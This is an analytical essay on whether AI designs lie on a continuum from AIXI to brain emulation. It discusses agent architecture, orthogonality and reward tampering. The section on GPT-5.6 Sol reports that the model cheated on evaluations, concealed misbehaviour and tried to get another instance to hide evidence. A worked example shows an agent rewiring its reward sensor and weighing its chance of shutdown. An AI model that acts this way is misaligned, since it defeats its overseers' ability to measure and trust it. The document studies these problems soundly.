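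An AI system can have a human-like character and still work in inhuman ways. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a version of Anthropic's Claude adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features computed the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. That explanation came from human writing about arithmetic and did not match the calculation. People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking, so the model isn't unlike a person in every way, but the mismatch shows that a conversation with the assistant is weak evidence about how the system works.

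### What rewards and tools change

Developers turn a predictor into an agent partly by training it with rewards. In one common method, they maximise the model's average reward minus a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for moving away from the original model's probabilities. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward.

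Suppose the original model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.9 and an unusual one with probability 0.1, and that the ordinary answer earns a reward of 0 and the unusual one a reward of 1. With β = 1, the trained model gives the unusual answer 23% of the time. This rises to 86% with β = 0.25 and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) pointed out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior.

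In this one respect, β sets the model's position between imitating human text and maximising reward. Even a small β does not turn the model into AIXI, because the rewards may come from human judgements and training may never discover answers that the original model would almost never give. Some developers have removed the penalty altogether, as Yu and colleagues did in DAPO (2025), a method for training models to reason.

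The limiting case is an agent that learns without human examples. AlphaZero, which Chai and Railton discuss, reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, and its play improved as its developers removed human input. Language models can learn in a similar way in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check many answers automatically. For most other tasks, people still choose the goal and judge the result.

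The other half of the change is tools, such as web search or code execution. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical language-model agent as a learned predictor joined to hand-coded software. Suppose such an agent runs a greenhouse. The software sends the predictor a text containing the temperature, a list of available tools and earlier notes. The predictor writes a request to open a vent, and the software checks that the request is allowed, moves the vent and adds the new temperature to the text. The cycle repeats until the task is finished. The software also determines what the agent remembers, how often it may retry and when it must stop.

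The paper calls the boundary between predictor and software the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' separation of mind and body. AIXI's Cartesian boundary is between the whole agent and its environment. In a language-model agent, the cut is inside the agent, and part of the agent's memory and decision-making is in the software. The agent's actions can affect that part, for example if it deletes a file containing its own notes. AIXI's definition doesn't include this problem.

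Brains have no comparable boundary between prediction and control. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep a person upright and breathing, while other circuits select actions and learn from rewards. The cortex, which makes many of the brain's predictions, evolved on top of these older systems and constantly exchanges signals with them. Prediction improved in animals because it helped them control their behaviour, whereas language model developers started with prediction and added control afterwards.

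This reversal works because human writing already contains the results of successful control. A boiler repair manual, for example, records which steps people found useful, so an agent can learn them without trial and error. Separating the predictor from the tools also lets developers log every request, block dangerous tools and run programs in isolation without retraining the predictor.

On the other hand, the predictor learns about the greenhouse only through text, so it may behave differently if the software reports the same temperature in another format. A small improvement to the software can also reveal abilities nobody had noticed. Learning from records gives the agent little practice at recovering from its own errors. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot correct mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Training the agent on its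 own attempts can help, because it then learns what to do after mistakes that the writers of the manual would not have made.

The paper identifies two ways of moving away from this arrangement. One is to keep the cut and leave more of the control to people. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' proposed Scientist AI, for example, would explain the world and estimate uncertainties but would not act on its own. The risk is that people might follow its advice so readily that they no longer made the decisions. The other way is to let the system learn more of the control itself, as in MuZero and Dreamer, which learn models of their environment and use them to choose better actions. Such agents might cope better with surprises, but outsiders would have fewer places to inspect or stop them.

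Language-model agents are already moving in the second direction. Developers now train them on whole sequences of tool use and reward the final result, so the agents learn when to search, retry or stop, though they still make their requests in text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this trend will continue unless people deliberately resist it, and that imitation of human writing will have less influence on what the agents do. Their control would then be organised more like a brain's, but their behaviour would depend more on reward, so they would not move steadily closer to either AIXI or a brain emulation.

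## Whether the designs can be put in one order

A range of designs is a continuum only if it meets three requirements. First, the designs must have an order, so that of any two, either one is nearer to AIXI or both are equally near. Second, whenever two designs are not equally near, a third must lie between them. Third, a small change in a design must make only a small change in its properties. The whole numbers have an order, but they fail the second requirement because no whole number lies between 5 and 6. The fractions from 0 to 1 meet the first two requirements, but a property that is 0 for every fraction below one half and 1 for the rest still changes abruptly.

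Designs that are programs can easily be put in one order, though it may not be a useful one. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program, including emulations of people. A program is a string of binary digits, which is also a number, so all minds could be listed in numerical order. The list leaves out AIXI, which no program computes, and neighbours on it may have nothing useful in common. Changing a program's last digit moves it by one place and might stop it working, while the same program written in two programming languages might appear far apart.

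A design between two others is also easy to construct. To prove that there are infinitely many designs, Yampolskiy imagines adding a delay after each step of a mind's computation. The delay is one nanosecond in the first design, two in the second, and so on. A delay of one and a half nanoseconds gives a design between the first two. But all these designs do the same calculations at different speeds, so changing the delay doesn't turn one kind of agent into another.

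Gradual change is harder because it depends on how we measure the difference between designs. A greenhouse controller that opens the vent above 30°C will open it below 30°C if someone replaces one > in its program with <. The two designs are close if we count the characters changed, but they behave in opposite ways. If we instead measure distance by behaviour, for example as the share of test situations in which two agents act differently, then close designs behave alike by definition, and requiring them to do so adds nothing. The gradation claim is therefore informative only if the distance is a difference in how the designs work and the property is something they do.

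### Joining two designs is too easy

Small edits can turn any program into any other. Suppose a programmer deletes a 10,000-character program for MC-AIXI-CTW one character at a time until the file is empty, then types in a million-character program for a whole brain emulation. This takes 1,010,000 single-character edits, and most of the files along the way won't run.

A better-chosen path might pass only through working agents. Yampolskiy asks whether one mind could gradually change into another without being destroyed, but leaves the question open. Checking such a path would also be difficult because, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the check, though this would wrongly reject some slow minds.

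A more promising path appears in a comment on Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, which lists four types of digital intelligence: transparent AI, whose programmers largely understand it; opaque AI; whole brain emulation; and hybrids. The commenter objected that transparency is a matter of degree, while emulation is a way of making an AI. The commenter suggested that a real hybrid could be made by starting with an emulation and replacing the parts its makers understood with designed modules.

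Suppose an emulation has three replaceable parts, for vision, memory and speech, which gives 2³ = 8 versions. A version with new vision and new memory is further from the original brain than one with new vision alone. But knowing which parts were replaced isn't enough to tell whether a version with only new vision is closer to the brain than one with only new memory. Replacement therefore gives only a partial order, which ranks 19 of the 28 pairs of versions. With ten parts there are 1,024 versions, and the partial order ranks only 11% of the pairs. Replacing every part also produces a collection of modules, which is more like OpenCog than AIXI.

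Any two systems can also be joined by choosing between them at random. Suppose one system scores 10 on a test and another scores 0. A combined design runs the first with probability p and otherwise runs the second, so its average score is 10p. These designs can be ordered by p, with another design always between any two, and the average score changes gradually as p goes from 0 to 1. When p is 0.5, the average is 5, but each run scores either 10 or 0. The same method could join a whole brain emulation to a thermostat, so joining two designs this way is not evidence that they have anything in common.

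Something similar can happen in training language models, where some abilities seem to appear suddenly as the models get larger. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, compared models trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. On tasks such as applying a rule to longer sequences than those in training, the results could split into a good group and a bad group. Depending on the seed, performance could improve smoothly with size or jump. The jumps came from continuous changes in how the results were distributed across seeds, although the split itself could appear abruptly, at sizes well below those at which most seeds succeeded.

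If 20% of training runs succeed at one model size and 30% at the next, the chance of success has changed only a little, but each trained model either has the ability or lacks it. Anyone who claims that change is gradual should therefore specify whether they mean one agent or the average of many, because someone who plans to build a single agent may never see anything like the average.

### Six designs on five scales

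If the designs from AIXI to a human emulation have a natural order, different ways of ranking them should give roughly the same order. The rankings in this table are this report's own judgements, not measurements. On each scale, 1 is the AIXI end: most derived from theory, most explicit goal, most computation, furthest from human values and most sharply separated from the world. An equals sign marks a tie.

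| Design | Theory or copying | Explicit goal | Computation | Human values | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 1 | 1= | 1 | 1= | 1= |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | 2 | 1= | 6 | 1= | 1= |
| OpenCog | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Language-model agent | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| AI that learns as a brain does | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Human emulation | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The designs can be ordered by how much they derive from theory and how much they copy from the human mind or brain. AIXI comes entirely from theory and MC-AIXI-CTW mostly does, while OpenCog also draws on ideas about human minds. A brain-like AI would take its layout and learning rules from the brain, and an emulation would copy almost everything from a particular brain. A language-model agent fits this scale badly, because its structure comes mostly from engineering and its knowledge mostly from human writing.

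The designs differ in how explicitly their goals are written. The only goal of AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW is to maximize reward, and it is explicit. OpenCog would have explicit goals but also form its own. A brain-like AI would have a written reward function, but the goals it developed would depend on what it learned. A language-model agent receives a written task, but its more general aims are spread through billions of parameters. A whole brain emulation has no written goal.

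In order of *computation*, AIXI comes first because it needs an infinite amount. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human emulation start at 10¹⁸ operations per second if it models individual neurons. A brain-like AI should need less, because an emulation has to reproduce fine details that a functional equivalent can leave out, as another commenter on Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft observed. A language model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations per token, or 7 × 10¹² per second at 50 tokens per second, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the lowest estimate for an emulation. OpenCog's place is a guess, since nobody has finished it. MC-AIXI-CTW comes last because it needed only seconds per move to play small games well.

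The designs can be ordered by how much their values would come from humans. AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW are at one end because they pursue whatever earns reward. OpenCog's makers hope to give it humane goals and teach it. A brain-like AI could have some human drives built in if researchers worked out how those drives operate. Language-model agents have already learned a good deal from human writing about what people approve of, although further training can disrupt this. An emulation is at the other end because it would start with one person's values, good or bad. The three designs in the middle could easily come in a different order.

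The designs can be ranked by separation, meaning how little an agent's own actions can affect the machinery that decides its next action. AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW can't affect any of theirs. An emulation in a simulated world might injure its simulated brain, but it couldn't rewrite the software that runs the emulation. A brain-like AI raised in a simulation would be similarly limited, though it would have more chance to alter itself if its makers later let it out. OpenCog's programs can rewrite one another, and a language-model agent may be able to delete its own notes or run code on the computer that hosts it. A living brain would be the least separated, because food, illness and injury all change how it works, but an emulation of that brain loses most of this contact with the world.

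The five scales agree only about AIXI. For each of the ten pairs of other designs, at least two scales give opposite orders. Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pictured every intelligence as a point in a space with one axis for each ability. One design is then clearly ahead of another only if it is behind on none of the axes. There is a 1 in 16 chance, 2 × (½)⁵, that five unrelated scales would all put two designs in the same order. On the ten pairs without AIXI, all five scales agree no more often than unrelated scales would be likely to.

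Ranking the designs by the computation they need conflicts most with a single order. Apart from AIXI, which needs infinite computation, the designs fall in exactly the reverse of their order from theory to copying. The emulation comes next to AIXI, and MC-AIXI-CTW, the program that approximates AIXI, comes furthest from it. One could object that this comparison is unfair because MC-AIXI-CTW plays only small games. To match a person's abilities, assuming it could do so at all, it would need far more computation and might move next to AIXI. But the emulation would still probably need more than a brain-like AI, so the computation needed along the supposed range would start at infinity, fall, and then rise again to a very large amount.

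A different range, based on computation, does have AIXI at one end, but an emulation is not at the other. *Dreams of AIXI* describes AIXI as the structure of universal intelligence as computation approaches infinity. Raising AIXItl's limits on program length and running time lets it consider more of the programs that AIXI considers. But giving an emulation more computation would only make it think faster or let its makers model the brain in finer detail, and neither would bring it closer to AIXI.

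### Sloman's discontinuities

The philosopher Aaron Sloman rejected the idea of a continuum in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". According to Yampolskiy, Sloman thought this space had many discontinuities but no neat division between things with minds and things without them. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain the differences by how the minds work. Yampolskiy lists 15 properties that Sloman used to divide up the space, such as whether a mind can model other minds, change its own programming or put off pursuing a goal. If each property were a yes-or-no matter and every combination were possible, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 kinds of mind. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, extends Sloman's idea to extraterrestrial intelligence and to every way of building AI.

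In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) accepted that parts of the space of designs are continuous. For example, a designer can make an agent think faster by small degrees. But moving from propositional logic to predicate logic is a discontinuous change. Propositional logic combines whole statements, so an agent that looks after 50 vents needs 50 statements to represent the rule that a sticking vent needs oil. Predicate logic can express the rule in one statement for any number of vents.

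Another of his discontinuities separates reactive agents from deliberative ones. A purely reactive agent, which he thought insects might be, responds as soon as the right conditions arise, unless another reaction blocks the response. It can't represent several possible actions, evaluate them and choose one before acting. A thermostat is reactive in this sense, while MC-AIXI-CTW deliberates by simulating possible futures.

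These examples are more convincing about mechanisms than about behaviour. If MC-AIXI-CTW ran only one simulation per move, it would have the machinery for deliberation but would hardly play better than an agent that guessed. Its play improves with more simulations. A designer can therefore cross one of Sloman's boundaries without a large immediate change in what the agent achieves. His argument undermines betweenness, since there may be no mechanism halfway between reacting and deliberating, but it doesn't show that performance must jump at the boundary.

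Sloman also distinguished changes an individual can go through from changes that need evolution or re-engineering. A tadpole becomes a frog, but he suspected that no environment could make a frog's egg develop into a giraffe. So a design could lie between two others even if neither could develop into it. He thought designs should be compared against the requirements they have to meet, and expected this to reveal trade-offs along several dimensions instead of a single best design.

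The other classifications that Yampolskiy surveys don't order designs from AIXI to the brain either. Goertzel sorts minds mainly by embodiment, including whether they control one body, several, a changing number or none. An emulation could fit any of these, depending on what its makers connected it to. J. Storrs Hall's classification comes closest to a single order, because it runs from "hypohuman" minds, which are less capable than people, to "hyperhuman" ones, which are much more capable. But it also includes "allohuman" minds, which are as capable as people, but in different areas. A scale of overall capability would put them level with humans and hide how they differ.

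### Clusters and gaps

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places existing systems in three spaces: one for living things without brains, one for animals and artificial agents, and one for people working with AI. It reports clusters separated by large gaps in all three. The second space has axes for computational complexity, interaction between agents, and agency. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, whereas living things range widely in agency.

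Solé and colleagues define agency as how much a system's choices affect its own continued existence. They use a viability function, which is higher the further a system is from breaking down, and add up its expected value over a period. Agency is the sensitivity of this total to the system's policy. Suppose a mouse's expected total is 0.9 if it runs from a cat and 0.2 if it ignores the cat, so its choice makes a difference of 0.7. A chess program will continue to exist whether it wins or loses, so its choice of move doesn't change its total.

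This definition could also put the two ends of the supposed range, AIXI and emulation, close together and living animals far from both. AIXI would have little or no agency because its equation assumes that the agent survives. An emulation would also have little if its makers could pause, copy or restart it whenever something went wrong, although the original brain had a great deal.

Solé and colleagues argue that the gaps reflect evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of present engineering, and that designs form "clustered regions rather than smooth continua". Their evidence supports the historical explanation better than it supports a permanent barrier. They describe the empty regions in the space of brainless systems as unrealised rather than impossible, and a mostly empty region in the space of people and AI filled up when large language models arrived.

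The gaps also have no definite width, because the researchers placed the systems relative to one another without measuring distances. Anyone could widen or narrow a gap by rescaling an axis. The maps give some reason to doubt that existing agents are spread evenly between two ends, but they can't rule out a continuum that includes designs nobody has built.

### When a single line is still useful

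A rough order can be useful even if it fails all three requirements. Clothes come in small, medium and large because tall people usually have longer arms and broader chests, although some short people have long arms. Similarly, a single order could summarise AI designs fairly well if the designs people actually build ranked similarly on the different scales.

Some of the rankings above support this defence. Without computation and separation, the other three scales put nine of the ten pairs of designs that exclude AIXI in the same order. They differ only on whether a language-model agent or a brain-like AI comes first. Three unrelated scales would agree on about a quarter of the pairs by chance. But the same person's picture of the field may have influenced all three rankings, so this agreement is weak evidence.

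The defence also looks better for the designs that exist. Of the six, people have built only MC-AIXI-CTW, language-model agents and, in part, OpenCog. These three fall in the same order on four of the scales and in the opposite order on computation. For a summary, a consistent reversal is as good as agreement, because we can turn the scale round and say that, among these three, the designs further from AIXI's theory use more computation. The pattern does not extend to AIXI itself, which needs more computation than any of them. So a single line may describe the middle of the range reasonably well without having AIXI at its end.

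To test whether the designs can be put in one order, researchers would need a varied sample of agents from many makers, since they would learn little about other designs from sixty agents built on one language model. They would have to choose the scales before seeing the results. They could measure computation on a common set of tasks, and human values by how often an agent agrees with people about the same dilemmas. They could measure how explicit a goal is by asking judges to predict an agent's actions from its written goal alone, and separation by the share of an agent's control files that its tools can alter. Tracing each design to theory or the brain would be hardest, because much of the engineering comes from neither.

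If every pair of the five scales had the same correlation r, with scales reversed where necessary, the best single line would account for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation. With r = 0.8 this is 84%, so the line would be a good summary. With r = 0.2 it is 36%, compared with 20% for uncorrelated scales. The researchers should also check that the line predicts something new about agents they left out when fitting it. Even a successful line might rank agents from weak to strong rather than from AIXI to the brain.

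*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists human cognitive processes for comparing AI systems with people. It warns that some of these processes may not matter in AI systems, which may also have processes that people lack. A score based on the list could therefore miss some of the ways an agent differs from people.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) starts from the biologist Michael Levin's view that cognition forms a continuum from cells to artificial agents. It takes this as a reason to measure what agents can do instead of arguing about which have minds. Yet it describes intelligence as a "multidimensional space of competencies", so one can accept Levin's continuum without ranking all agents in a single order.

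Language-model agents, which the table above treats as one design, may differ from each other along more than one dimension. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts them by what each part does, such as perception, memory or reasoning, and by how the parts are arranged, for example in a loop. Its rule for choosing categories is that a designer must be able to change either without changing the other. In practice, the makers of real agents might still nearly always pair certain functions with certain arrangements. If researchers turned both into numerical scales and found no correlation between them, the best single line would account for only half the variation among these agents.

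## What the two ends show about designs in between

Even if AI designs don't fall in one order, AIXI and whole brain emulation might still be representative of the others. Examples can be representative by showing what is possible, by setting limits on the other cases, or by being typical of them. In a school class, the tallest pupil shows that a pupil can be that tall, and the tallest and shortest together set limits on everyone else's height. But neither is typical, so someone who had met only those two would not know how tall most of the class are.

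These three uses need different support. A single example can prove that something is possible, but establishing a limit requires a reason that applies to every design. Calling an example typical requires knowing how often similar designs occur, which depends on who builds them and how.

The two ends set some limits, even without an order for the designs between them. AIXI sets an upper bound on average reward, and an emulation would set one on the computing power needed for a person's abilities. If a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second can emulate a person, then the most efficient system with those abilities needs no more than that. But most arguments about the dangers of AI concern an agent's goals, which neither limit addresses.

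### Armstrong's argument from both ends

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay highly intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't act sensibly. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use. He claims that a highly intelligent agent could exist with almost any other goal. By intelligence he means effectiveness at achieving goals, whatever happens inside the agent.

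AIXI maximises whatever reward signal it receives, and any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards the agent when the goal is met. AIXI's equation is the same whether the signal rewards tomatoes or weeds. In theory, then, high intelligence doesn't restrict an agent's goals.

This step has a gap, because an agent can sometimes get its reward without achieving the goal, for example by pressing on the scale that weighs the tomatoes. Armstrong mentions that measuring a goal raises subtle problems but sets them aside. A commenter on the second part of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue illustrated one with a machine meant to maximise paperclips that puts one paperclip in a box of mirrors. A utility function defined over actual paperclips would avoid this, but someone would have to write it for a machine that knows about paperclips only through its sensors.

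Since AIXI can't exist, Armstrong next imagines an agent with AIXI's resources that designs the most effective agent for its goal that could exist in our universe. Anyone who denies that such a designed agent is possible must also accept that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive, which Armstrong finds extraordinarily hard to believe. His reasoning works best for goals that require a lot of planning. For a simple goal, such as keeping a lamp lit for an hour, the most effective agent might be a timer.

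Armstrong uses the other end of the range, whole brain emulation, to argue that people could build agents with many different goals. An emulation of a person would have that person's goals, and human goals already range from saintliness to enjoying public executions. Builders could then use rewards to push an emulation's goals further. They could also pair an intelligent agent that wants to survive with a simple monitor that erases the agent unless it serves some other goal. The combined system would use the agent's intelligence to pursue that other goal.

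To cover AIs more intelligent than people, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the action that best serves its goal. Anyone who thinks superhuman intelligence requires particular goals would have to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that nobody could use one this way.

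These arguments are all about what is possible. Armstrong says they don't prove the thesis for agents that people could build, though they make it more likely. He thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

The argument does not establish how probable each combination of intelligence and goals is. If 1,000 projects each produced a highly intelligent agent, and 999 of the agents were kind while one wanted only to calculate the digits of pi, intelligence would be compatible with both goals. The same would be true if the numbers were reversed. Goertzel's Interdependency Thesis, that intelligence and goals are correlated in practice, could be true in either case.

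Goertzel doubted that a superintelligence would keep the goal of calculating pi, because the task needs so little intelligence. A commenter replied that people already spend happy lives on pi, proving theorems about it and building computers to find more digits. This answers the claim that pi couldn't occupy an intelligent mind well, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to have that goal.

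Another commenter on Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks great optimization power reveals something about an agent's goals. That seems right if intelligence is all we know about the agent. But someone predicting the outcome of a real project also knows something about its designers, methods and training data. A further comment was that evolution favours cooperation, so "arbitrary" goal systems tend not to evolve. This is at least a claim about how often such systems arise, though it may not apply to an AI that didn't evolve or doesn't need partners.

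### Hazards derived from AIXI

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) tried to predict the hazards of future AI from the mathematical structure of agents, using variants of AIXI that need only finite computation. Eric Drexler had coined the term "exploratory engineering" for working out from known physical laws what future devices could do. The physicist Richard Feynman reasoned this way in 1959 when he argued that a whole encyclopaedia could fit on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than that.

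Their main example comes from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who showed in 2011 that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their own inputs to maximise reward. To see why, suppose an agent in a greenhouse earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle by growing tomatoes. It could instead spend ten cycles rewiring its reward sensor, earning nothing, and then earn 1 per cycle. Over m cycles, growing tomatoes earns 0.6m and rewiring earns m − 10, so an agent that plans more than 25 cycles ahead will prefer to rewire. If there is a 20% chance that someone catches the agent and shuts it down before the higher reward begins, it will prefer to rewire only when it plans more than 40 cycles ahead.

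Daniel Dewey showed that reward-maximizing agents will locate and modify whatever generates their rewards. For example, an agent that gets its rewards from people would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. Hibbard found that an agent can avoid this if it knows something about its environment in advance and has a utility function defined in terms of its own model of the world. Such an agent, if meant to grow tomatoes, would predict that rewiring its sensor produces no tomatoes.

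The comparison with physics is loose, as Muehlhauser and Hibbard partly acknowledge. Physical laws apply to every device, but no law requires future AI to maximise reward. Their prediction applies to agents that maximise reward, can affect its source and can work out how. Designs that meet these conditions have the problem, even if they otherwise resemble a brain more than AIXI, and there is no reason to expect it in others.

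### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed as cheating. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's system card also acknowledged some cheating, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

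The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task the model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

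These results resemble what Ring and Orseau predicted, since the model raised its score by interfering with the test instead of doing the work, but the cause may be different. An AIXI-like agent tampers because it calculates that tampering will bring more reward. METR's tests were not part of GPT-5.6 Sol's training, so the model had no reward to gain from them. It may have cheated because similar tricks had earned rewards in training, or because it treated passing the tests as the real task. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Learned habits explain this more easily than a calculation in which the reward stays the same whatever the wording.

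Even without AIXI, anyone who knew about pupils who steal exam papers, or about rats that stimulate their own brains for reward, could have made the general prediction that AI systems would cheat. Muehlhauser and Hibbard themselves mention people who take addictive drugs, and they describe experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. The rats pressed it again and again, even when this meant not eating.

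The formal models were more useful for finding what the problem depends on. They suggest, for instance, that an agent that plans further ahead has more to gain from tampering, and that a different kind of goal could remove the incentive. Hibbard's solution is hard to test on a language model, because developers don't write a utility function defined in terms of the language model's own model of the world. The effect of planning ahead would be easier to test. Researchers could train agents that differ only in how far into the future they count rewards, then give them a chance to tamper in a way that reduces their reward at first. If the agents with longer horizons don't tamper more often, the formal models are a poor guide to such agents.

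Predictions from the two ends agree here because people and AIXI-like agents both respond to rewards whose source they can affect. Hibbard got the idea for his solution from people, most of whom avoid addictive drugs because they foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they now consider bad. The shared cause, rather than their position between the two ends, gives a reason to expect the same problem in other designs.

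### A prediction from childhood

People also make predictions from the human end of the range. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), another of Muehlhauser's dialogues, thought it self-evident that an AGI made by directly emulating or simulating the brain's algorithms would start like a human child. Nobody has built such an AGI, so this is untested, but we can use existing systems to test a related prediction, that an AI that learns human rules will adopt them as its own, as most children do.

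In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, why AIs wouldn't internalise ethical prohibitions when most children do. Alexander wondered whether evolution had prepared children to interpret punishment as a moral lesson. A mind without that preparation might learn only to avoid punishment. Yudkowsky answered that this and several other things would go wrong at once. He said that even if one or three of them went exactly as they do in children, that would not be enough to save us.

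GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is evidence against the prediction in its simplest form. Human writing is full of disapproval of cheating, yet some of the model's strategies broke the task's rules. METR also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to instruct another instance to hide the evidence. Since the model hid what it did, it had probably learned that people would object, but this knowledge did not stop it.

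This evidence is weaker than it looks because people cheat too, especially when only a machine checks their work. A fair comparison would give skilled programmers the same tasks with the same loopholes. Even if the programmers cheated much less, the result would apply only to AI that learns from text and rewards as GPT-5.6 Sol did. An AI with a child's innate drives might respond differently to the same rules.

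### How typical human minds are

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that humans "are not good examples of minds-in-general". One reason is that people are so similar. An eye needs a retina, a lens, a cornea, an iris and an optic nerve. If each part depended on a separate gene that only 20% of people had, just 1 person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. A complicated organ can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has the genes for all its parts, and Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the parts of the mind. A psychologist who studies a million people therefore learns a lot about one design of mind but very little about others.

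Yudkowsky later pictured all human minds as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds. He argued that if we consider every mind that a trillion bits or fewer could specify, a claim about all of them has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. He concluded that people should resist generalising about all minds. He also suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which share some molecular machinery. A reader objected that shared parts are a poor measure of similarity, since *Hamlet* is more like a Russian play than an English menu, even though every English document contains the word "the".

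Yudkowsky's advice about generalising is sound, but the share of possible minds that are human-like is harder to establish. Yampolskiy's method of adding delays turns any mind into infinitely many, so without some way to weight minds, that share has no definite value. AIXI's universal prior would provide weights, but they would depend on the choice of reference machine. Limiting programs to a trillion bits makes their number finite, but most of them wouldn't do anything resembling thinking.

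Goertzel told Anna Salamon that nobody proposes to build a random mind. Suppose the acceptable designs cover a millionth of a dartboard. A random throw will hit them once in a million tries, but a skilled player might hit them half the time. We can't infer the player's skill from the size of the target, so we can't use the rarity of human-like minds as the probability that an AI will be unfriendly. This doesn't show that Goertzel could build an acceptable AI. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a random mind would almost never want to torture simulated people, whereas a small mistake by someone trying to build a friendly AI might produce one that did.

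The skill builders need depends partly on how many things they have to get right. If human-like values require ten features, and the builders get each one right 80% of the time independently, they will get all ten right only 11% of the time. This would support Yudkowsky's answer to Alexander. But features that come from the same human-like architecture might succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case the builders would get all ten right 80% of the time. The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Goertzel therefore depends less on how many kinds of mind are possible than on whether copying some human features tends to produce the others.

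### Whether efficiency leads back to the brain

Cannell argued that practical AI would probably resemble the brain, even if most possible minds do not, because the brain is close to the best learning machine that could run on about 10 watts. By his estimate, the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each of which signals about once a second. Sending a signal about a millimetre through the brain's wiring takes around 10⁻¹³ joules, so the total is about 10 watts. He thought ordinary wires couldn't use much less energy. A graphics chip of the time performed perhaps 10¹⁸ switching operations per second, 10,000 times the brain's rate of synaptic signals, without approaching human intelligence.

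Cannell concluded that any practical AGI would be roughly brain-like, and that people could raise it safely with the methods they use for children. As further support, he wrote in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that some artificial neural networks develop internal representations similar to those in the corresponding regions of the cortex. If efficient designs all tend towards the same solution, the brain could be typical of the AI that people build without being typical of all possible minds.

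But a brain with efficient wiring may still think inefficiently. A reader asked Cannell whether a differently organised brain could get more intelligence out of the same number of signals. His calculation doesn't settle this, because a brain that used its signals badly would need just as much energy to send them. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper gives a reason to think that better organisations exist. He wrote that evolution "often finds good ways, but rarely the best ways". Evolution can't plan ahead, so every step towards a complex organ has to be useful at the time, whereas a designer can change several parts at once.

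Yudkowsky also thought that intelligence depends on many specialised parts, and that AI had failed so far because researchers kept looking for a single principle. The later success of simple learning methods supports Cannell on this point, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are organised like brains. Cannell has pointed out that AI systems began to match human performance once their training used about as much computation as a brain uses to learn. This suggests that AI systems and brains need similar amounts of computation to learn, but they could still learn by different methods.

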